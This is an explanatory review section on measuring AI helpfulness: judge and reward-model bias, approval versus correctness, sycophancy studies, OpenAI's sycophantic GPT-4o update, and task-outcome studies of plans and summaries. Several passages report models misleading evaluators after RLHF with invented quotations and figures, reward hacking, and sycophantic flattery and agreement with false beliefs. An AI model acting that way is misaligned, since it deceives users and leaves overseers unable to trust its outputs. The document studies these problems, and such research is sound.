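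A judge or reward model that agrees with people on ordinary outputs therefore needs testing again on outputs from any model trained or selected to score well on it. People should compare a new sample of those outputs, and researchers should check the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. The sample also has to be large enough to detect a bias. If a judge and a person disagree on 28% of pairs, as in part of Kirk and colleagues' study, the estimated difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 10 points with 25 inputs and about 2.6 points with 400. Many of the improvements reported for new training methods are smaller than 10 points, so a check on 25 inputs could easily miss a bias big enough to account for them.

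## Approval compared with correctness

Researchers usually check judge models and reward models against people's choices, which assumes that the people chose well. Testing that assumption requires questions whose answers are already known from a more reliable method. Evaluators judge whether each of a model's answers is right, and researchers compare these verdicts with the known answers. Doing this before and after alignment training shows whether approval and correctness rise together.

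### Approval of wrong answers

The overall approval rate can't show this on its own, because it rises both when a model gives more correct answers and when its wrong answers become more convincing. The false positive rate helps to separate the two. It is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

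The table shows an invented example in which evaluators judge 100 answers from a model before training, then 100 from each of two trained versions.

| | Before training | More persuasive version | More accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Correct answers approved | 35 | 35 | 63 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| Approval | 55% | 67% | 67% |
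| False positive rate | 40% | 64% | 40% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 35% | 47% | 31% |

Both trained versions reach 67% approval. In the more accurate version, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 90%. In the more persuasive version, that share stays at 50%, while the false positive rate rises from 40% to 64%.

### The QuALITY experiment

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. They cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it.

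The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The 35 evaluators were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Wen and colleagues hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially any who blindly agreed with the model. For each of 250 questions, an evaluator saw the full passage, the two answer options, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to say how confident they were that the model was right, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned $3 for a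 correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports a change of −1.8 points under the general reward model. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

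Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Their sampling method implies about 100 such questions, which gives the difference between two rates a standard error of about 7 points. A rise of 24 points is therefore unlikely to be chance. The rises in approval are less certain. By the same simple calculation, their standard error is at least 4 points.

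Carelessness doesn't explain the result either, because evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and error rates rose for 71% of them with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. But a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so most evaluators could only check parts of it against the argument.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were harder to fault. It had sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, but now it was more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with made-up quotations full of figures. The evaluator agreed, citing the figures.

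Wen and colleagues also trained a model with correctness as the reward. It gave more correct answers, but approval did not rise as much, because its arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Approval can therefore fail to reflect a real improvement, as well as rise without one.

### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in this experiment. They reran its code and, as in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

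The code showed that the reward models received the question, the options and the argument but not the story, so they could check only whether the argument sounded right, not whether the answer was right. The language model received the story cut to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the answer, it judged that they did not for 86% to 88% of examples. These judgements were probably reliable, since GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. The language model could therefore do little to become more accurate, but it could still learn to sound more convincing.

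They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. Llama 2 can't read passages this long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model explain its reasoning before answering, and made some smaller changes. In a third run, they kept the new model and the other changes but put the two faults back.

| Set-up | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
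|---|---|---|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| Faults fixed, newer model and other changes | 49% | 72% |
| Newer model and other changes, faults put back | not given | close to 50% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between the last two rows is strong evidence that the missing text kept accuracy from rising. But the 23-point gain may overstate the effect of training with the reward model. A model that can read the whole story should start well above 49%, and Chandna and colleagues attribute the low start mostly to limited supervised training. Some of the gain may therefore reflect an ability that Llama 3.1 already had.

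The third run also complicates their explanation. They say the two faults entirely account for the reward hacking in the original, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But when they put the faults back, accuracy did not fall, so the older model or some other setting must have contributed. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance could still be learning to mislead people. They did not ask people to judge the model's answers.

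According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have all of it either. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study, the source of the task-specific training data, had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. An appendix to that paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, which did include part of it, so readers could not have worked out what had happened.

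In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the original paper's three set-ups, leaving out the task-specific reward model and the programming task. They did not separate the effect of using a newer model from the effect of reasoning before answering, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers.

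### What is left of the finding

The faults were in the training, not in the human evaluation, where evaluators had the full passage and the answer key was sound. The study still shows that experienced readers with three minutes per question can approve many more of a model's wrong answers after the model is trained, even though its accuracy has not improved. This is good evidence against treating hurried approval as a measure of correctness.

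It is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect and how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but think the faults greatly exaggerated the result. When the reward model can check answers against the source, being right is an easier way to earn reward. But many real requests come without a source, and a rater comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the reward model that was not given the story.

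*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a separate study, also found that approval rose alongside misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" became 9.8% more common, empty rhetoric 6.1%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, 4.1%. These figures measure style and framing rather than wrong answers, so they support the general concern but don't replace the QuALITY result.

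### Agreeing with the user

People may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is a particular problem for helpfulness scores when the user gives the score.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

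To see whether human preferences could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic-HH data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

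Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much that feature matters. If the responses differ only in one feature, with a weight of 0.24, there is a 56% chance that people prefer the response with more of it.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. The model based on these features predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features captured much of what that reward model could learn. However, these are associations, and they depend on GPT-4 labelling the features correctly.

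In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote responses that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from being persuaded rather than flattered.

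Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though all were present before it started. Best-of-n sampling reduced two kinds. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, it selected less sycophantic responses. It could therefore partly detect sycophancy, but did not normally penalise it enough.

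Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability $p$ before reinforcement learning. For light optimisation, the change in that probability is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \lambda\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

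where $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation (the reciprocal of the KL penalty's weight), and the terms in brackets are the average rewards for responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them. If $p$ is 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and agreeing responses score 0.2 higher, $p$ rises by about 2.4 points. If the model agrees only 2% of the time at first, $p$ rises by just 0.2 points. Under heavy optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards can then increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. This may be one reason why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects.

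Agreement can be appropriate, but the earlier analysis of preferences did not separate agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic-HH. A judge model rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its decisions about inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. The gap in the table is how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

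| | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

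In Anthropic-HH, raters rewarded agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. This weakens the case that they just liked flattery of users, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favour agreement in general. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying because raters there favoured agreement more when the claims were invalid. They were judging responses to their own messages, while the Anthropic-HH crowdworkers were playing the part of a user, which may explain some of the difference. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no overall preference for agreement.

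### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

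The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in 14 models. Putting a profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

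Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which it treats as a proxy for usefulness, and the results were generally good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

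Afterwards, it announced these changes to its checks:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Spot checks by people who talk to the model at length count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.
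- OpenAI will improve its automated tests and user trials, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published description of how they should behave.

A shorter statement from the company, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

The first three changes address the failure most directly, because they allow other evidence to override users' approval. Feedback from volunteers may help less, because the users in the original trial had also liked the model, and more ratings of the same kind could repeat the mistake.

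This account is the company's own early assessment. It gives no figures for how much sycophancy increased, and because several things changed at once, it can't show how much the new reward contributed. The episode is still a clear case of a model passing tests of helpfulness and user preference while behaving in a way its developers considered unacceptable. Chandna and colleagues caution that the model was trained on users' ratings of their own conversations, which may encourage flattery more than training on paid annotators' choices does.

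### Helping evaluators find errors

If evaluators approve wrong answers because they don't have time to check them, a model might help by pointing out possible errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries written by a model, by people doing their best, and by people who had planted an error that was hard to spot. In half of their tasks, the labellers also received up to eight critiques written by the same model.

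| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted errors found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted errors are better evidence that the help worked than the lower ratings, which could also mean that labellers accepted unfair criticism. The people who planted the errors knew what was wrong. They also judged whether the other reported flaws were valid, and the share they judged valid hardly changed. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers also found more serious ones.

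Labellers still missed more than half of the planted errors. Saunders and colleagues also gave critiques to people who were choosing between two outputs, the kind of judgement behind most win rates. Human-written critiques made those choices significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to be due to chance. The models also seemed able to detect some flaws that they did not mention, so a model's critique may not include every flaw it can recognise.

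Evaluators may also trust the assistant too much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with high-quality human labels. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority view of several raters 71.3%.

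The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict produced no significant overall gain. Raters who saw the verdict did better than unaided raters when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

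A method that used the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise the majority view of raters who had seen evidence, was 91.3% accurate. With unaided raters, the same method was 89.3% accurate. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the researchers collected the unaided ratings first and let the same people return. In a later round, unaided raters had improved enough to raise the method's accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped raters, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

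Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of debate on QuALITY. Short debates did not make judges more accurate in early experiments. In a later experiment, the judges could not see the passage they were asked about, though the debaters could. These judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for one answer.

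For their own study, Carro and colleagues used 507 human judgements on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and recorded what people believed before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, meant to resemble RLHF, did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and its judges were still wrong about two times in five afterwards. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

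## Whether people do better with the output

People usually ask for a summary or an answer to help them do something else, such as make a decision or finish a piece of work. The most direct test of helpfulness is therefore to measure the task outcome, which is how accurately and quickly people complete a task using the output. This comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "helpful" than people's approval of the output does. It also covers more than correctness, because a correct answer can still be too confusing to use.

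Few studies measure task outcomes, partly because of the cost. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, spent $4,000 on a user study of 300 questions, while most of the reward models they tested needed about three hours each on one processor. The task must also have a result that researchers can check, which rules out most requests for advice or creative writing. Different people have to try each output for the same question, because a first attempt may give away the answer, so the results depend partly on who received which output.

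Asking people to predict how much an output will help is easier than measuring it, but their predictions can be badly wrong. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one group predicted how long simple tasks such as arithmetic would take with and without an AI chatbot, and another group did the tasks. People expected the chatbot to cut the average time from 99 seconds to 43. The measured average fell from 94 seconds to 86, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. It made the work feel easier, but by less than people expected. In a further experiment, people who had just used the chatbot were more inclined to think it saved time.

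### Plans people preferred and plans that helped

Balepur and colleagues directly compared preferences with task outcomes, using 150 multi-step mathematics questions and 150 trivia questions that required several facts. For each question, a language model wrote two sets of step-by-step instructions, or plans, for finding the answer without giving it away. The researchers asked for plans that differed in strategy, detail and number of steps, and checked the results by hand.

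Most of the 126 users first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The system then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. An answer counted as accurate if it was right on the first try. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to answer a question by following a plan.

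About eight or nine people followed each plan, so a plan could look good just because stronger users happened to receive it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each exam question is and how able each student is from the same set of results. Here, each combination of a question and a plan counts as one exam item. The probability that a user answers correctly is:

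$$P(a_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

In this formula, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if user $j$ answers item $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the user's skill, and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. The term $\gamma_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, as in the reward model's loss. A user whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

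Suppose $\gamma_i$ is 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0 with the better plan and 1 with the worse one. A strong user (skill 1) has a 50% chance of success with the worse plan, while a weak user (skill −1) has only a 27% chance with the better one. If the worse plan went mostly to strong users and the better plan mostly to weak ones, the worse plan would have the higher average score. But the strong users also do well on other questions, so the method can account for their skill and still identify the better plan.

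A similar equation uses the same underlying difficulty to predict how long correct answers take, so one number reflects both accuracy and speed. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes from the plans. The plan with the lower difficulty counts as more useful.

### How well preferences predicted usefulness

The table shows how often each method picked the plan that turned out to be more useful to people. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ties count as half.

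| Method of choosing | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge model | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results when GPT-4o followed the plans itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

No method reached 63%. With 150 questions in each subject, the standard error is about 4 points, so users' preferences were not clearly better than guessing in either subject. On trivia, the reward models matched users' preferences 60% to 66% of the time, noticeably more often than they identified the more useful plan. In mathematics, they did about equally well at both.

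Users were about equally fast and accurate whether they were randomly assigned the plan they had chosen or the one they had rejected. This comparison tests whether people are good at choosing plans for themselves, even if the majority's choice doesn't suit everyone.

In one mathematics question, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games. She made four one-point free throws and five two-point shots in each game, and users had to work out how many three-point shots she averaged per game. One plan was to subtract 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots from the season total, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-point shots, and then divide by 15 games to get three. The other was to divide 345 by 15 first to get 23 points per game, then subtract 4 and 10, which leaves 9 points, or three shots. Most users preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who followed it were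 right on the first try, compared with everyone who followed the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the first method was more familiar. The second uses smaller numbers, which may have made mistakes less likely.

Some problems showed up only when people used the plans. One trivia question asked where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. The plan that users preferred had them look this up in a single search, which sent one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split it into two searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by GPT-4o on the least useful plans. Most of these failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking that every step is correct would miss much of what makes a plan hard to use.

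Superficial features predicted preferences better than they predicted usefulness. Balepur and colleagues used five features: the number of steps, their length, the variety of words, readability, and how many words the plan shared with the question. Together these explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% in models' preferences, but only about 5% of the variation in usefulness on trivia and none in mathematics. Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, unlike the raters in earlier studies who favoured longer answers. On trivia, shorter plans did help people more.

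### How much of the gap is noise

The labels for which plan is more useful are themselves uncertain. Suppose that 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 70% with the other. If nine people try each, the better plan will come out ahead on accuracy only about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Even someone who always chose the better plan would then seem to be wrong in almost a third of cases. If preferences pick the better plan with probability $p$, the labels are right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the measured agreement is:

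$$pq + (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

With $q$ at 0.69, a true rate of 60% would be measured as 54%, which is the average for users' preferences across the two subjects. The real labels should be more reliable than those in this example because they also use completion times. Still, the published figures may somewhat understate how well users chose plans.

Balepur and colleagues checked the labels in several ways. Five runs of the estimation always agreed on which plan in a pair was better, and the conclusion held when they measured usefulness by accuracy or time alone. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on the statistical method, but they all used the same few attempts per plan, so they can't show that new users would produce the same labels.

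The comparison between people who received their preferred plan and people who didn't is stronger evidence, because it needs no labels and draws on far more attempts. But it would give the same result if most pairs of plans were about equally useful. The researchers report that accuracy and times differed clearly between the better and worse plans, but they sorted the plans using those same results, which would create some difference even between identical plans. Examples like the basketball question suggest that some plans did differ in usefulness, but don't show how common this was.

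In this study, people gained little or nothing from getting the plan they preferred, either because they couldn't tell which was better or because the plans were often about equally good. The finding probably applies best to instructions, advice and computer code, whose flaws may appear only in use. It probably applies less well to summaries, which readers can assess without carrying out any steps. The study also tested plans rather than finished answers, and users gave their preferences before trying a plan. They might have judged the plans more accurately afterwards.

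### Using a summary in place of the document

Extrinsic evaluation means judging a summary by how well people do another task with it. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) gave graduate students either full news articles or summaries of them, and had the students answer questions about the articles, choose subject tags for them, or rate how similar two articles were. The summaries came from people and eight automatic systems, and were of similar length. No student saw two versions of the same article, and each saw equal numbers of texts from every source.

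The table shows some of the results. BRIO is a model trained on news summaries, and GPT-3 wrote its summaries from an instruction alone.

| Text provided | Questions: correct, time | Tagging: correct, time | Similarity: correlation with reference scores, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 51%, 212 s | 88%, 73 s | 0.62, 38 s |
| Human summary | 27%, 83 s | 91%, 34 s | 0.71, 20 s |
| BRIO summary | 31%, 90 s | 90%, 26 s | 0.70, 21 s |
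| GPT-3 summary | 20%, 84 s | 90%, 29 s | 0.67, 21 s |
| Opening sentences | 25%, 84 s | 88%, 31 s | 0.45, 23 s |

Summaries saved people time on every task. For tagging and judging similarity, people were about as accurate with summaries as with the full article, and the small differences may be due to chance. They answered far fewer questions correctly with summaries, however. The ranking of the systems also changed with the task, which a single helpfulness score would not show. GPT-3's summaries were the second most useful of the nine kinds for tagging and the second least useful for answering questions. They gave the main point but often left out details. For example, GPT-3's summary of a story about a missing pensioner omitted his name and age, which BRIO's included.

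The results also depended on which text the questions came from. The questions in the table came from the full articles. When Pu and colleagues took questions from the human summaries instead, people who read these summaries got 54% right and people who read the full articles got 32%. This was partly because the answer key covered only what was in the summary, so a correct answer from the article could be marked wrong.

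ROUGE is a poor guide to people's preferences, but it was a better guide to how well they answered questions. Across the eight automatic systems, its single-word version had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of correct answers, but only 0.51 with tagging accuracy and 0.40 with accuracy in judging similarity. A summary that shares more words with the reference probably keeps more names and numbers, which helps with factual questions. The correlations were much lower for individual summaries, so ROUGE may help in choosing a system for question answering but not in identifying which of its summaries are useful.

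Professionals often have to check a model's summary against the source, which can use up the time it saves. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight doctors answered 19 questions about patients' heart failure, using either the medical record alone or the record with a model's summary. They took 10.3 minutes on average without the summary and 9.5 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a trial in which 17 doctors either wrote discharge summaries themselves or edited a language model's drafts. Editing was about a minute faster on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Both studies were too small to rule out a useful saving.

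Some researchers have a program do the task to avoid the cost of testing people. *DistillNote* (2025) trained models to predict heart failure from clinical notes or from summaries of them. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter, but prediction scores fell by only 1.2% to 4.0%. This shows that the summaries kept information relevant to the diagnosis, but not that a doctor could find and use it. In the study of plans, what helped GPT-4o matched what helped people only 57% to 63% of the time, so a program may be a poor substitute for a person.

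### When ratings and understanding agree

Researchers can also test how well people understand a text by asking them questions about it. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 150 people without medical training read summaries, written by humans or GPT-4, of biomedical research. They rated the two kinds similarly for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in understanding.

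Readers still tended to understand a summary slightly better when they found it clear. When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation higher, their score on the questions was 4 to 5 percentage points higher on average, after allowing for differences between readers and between research papers. The link was too weak to show which kind of summary worked better overall.

In a study of health summaries, people on average gave personalised summaries higher ratings than expert-written ones and also understood them better. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, had 50 people read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other papers, the same people first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary to suit them. Their average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones.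 They also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. A developer who chose between the two kinds of summary by their ratings would therefore also have chosen the kind people understood better.

Even so, ratings and comprehension were almost uncorrelated across readers in both conditions. The study also can't show that personalisation caused the improvement. Everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones, and talking to the chatbot may have taught people something before they read its summary. Chan and colleagues included only people who finished all six readings, who may have been more motivated than those who dropped out.

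*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) also found that approval and understanding can improve together, though the approval was of scientists, not of the text. According to PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists*, the comprehension experiment had 250 participants and 20 pairs of texts. People understood the research better and wrote more accurate accounts of it after reading simple GPT summaries than after reading more complex ones from the journal *PNAS*. Across the work as a whole, the simpler texts also improved people's view of scientists.

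The comparison texts may explain why GPT's summaries helped readers in this experiment but did worse than human ones in the study by Guo and colleagues. The *PNAS* texts were complex, while the human summaries in Guo's study were already in plain language. Readers can easily notice that one text is much harder to follow than another, but when both are fluent, they may not realise that one has left them with a poorer understanding.

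### Sycophancy and task outcomes

Earlier studies found that people's choices between responses can favour sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether people also rate a sycophantic assistant more highly after talking to it, and whether the conversation changes what they believe or produce. The study compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, three of which had standing instructions about how to behave. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy and independent judgement first while staying respectful, the "soft" version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the "hard" version to agree with users even when they were wrong. The fourth version, the baseline, had no special instructions about its behaviour.

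The researchers first tested the four versions on standard benchmarks. They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions with a randomly assigned version. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, received feedback from one of the versions at least twice, and revised their drafts. A separate language model, which was not told which version had given the feedback, graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

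| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges from a user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect rating, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction rating, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions that lowered people's confidence in their opinion | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
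| Average improvement in writing score | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four versions had similar knowledge, but the objective one was much better at keeping to a correct answer when a user challenged it. People rated it lowest for respect and satisfaction and trusted it less than the baseline. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not significantly raise its ratings. One reason may be that the baseline was already sycophantic. On one benchmark, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version.

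These differences in approval did not clearly match differences in outcomes. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion after talking to the objective version than after talking to the baseline, but that isn't necessarily a bad result on a contested question. The final emails were also of similar quality, although people who used the objective version added more to their drafts than those who used the soft one.

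The gap in the title is between accuracy on factual benchmarks and ratings from discussions of opinions with no right answer. Naveed and Fain therefore can't say whether people would prefer a less accurate assistant when they needed a fact. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

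The writing results don't show that the four versions were equally useful either. The confidence intervals allow final quality to differ from the baseline by up to about 0.2 points, which is large compared with the average improvement of 0.3. Every participant received feedback from some version, so part of that improvement may have come just from revising the email. Sycophancy may do more harm on harder tasks. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues, who found that a sycophantic assistant could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions while solving technical problems.

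## Training on one kind of text and testing on another

People will send a widely used model many requests unlike those in its alignment training. A high score on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how well the model will handle these requests, so researchers also test models on a different kind of text. Most commonly, they train a model to summarise Reddit posts and then have it summarise news articles.

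### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues set the pattern in 2020 by testing models trained on Reddit summaries on news articles. Labellers rated the news summaries of models trained with human feedback much higher than those of models that had only learned to imitate Reddit summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on CNN/DailyMail's own reference summaries, with summaries only about half as long.

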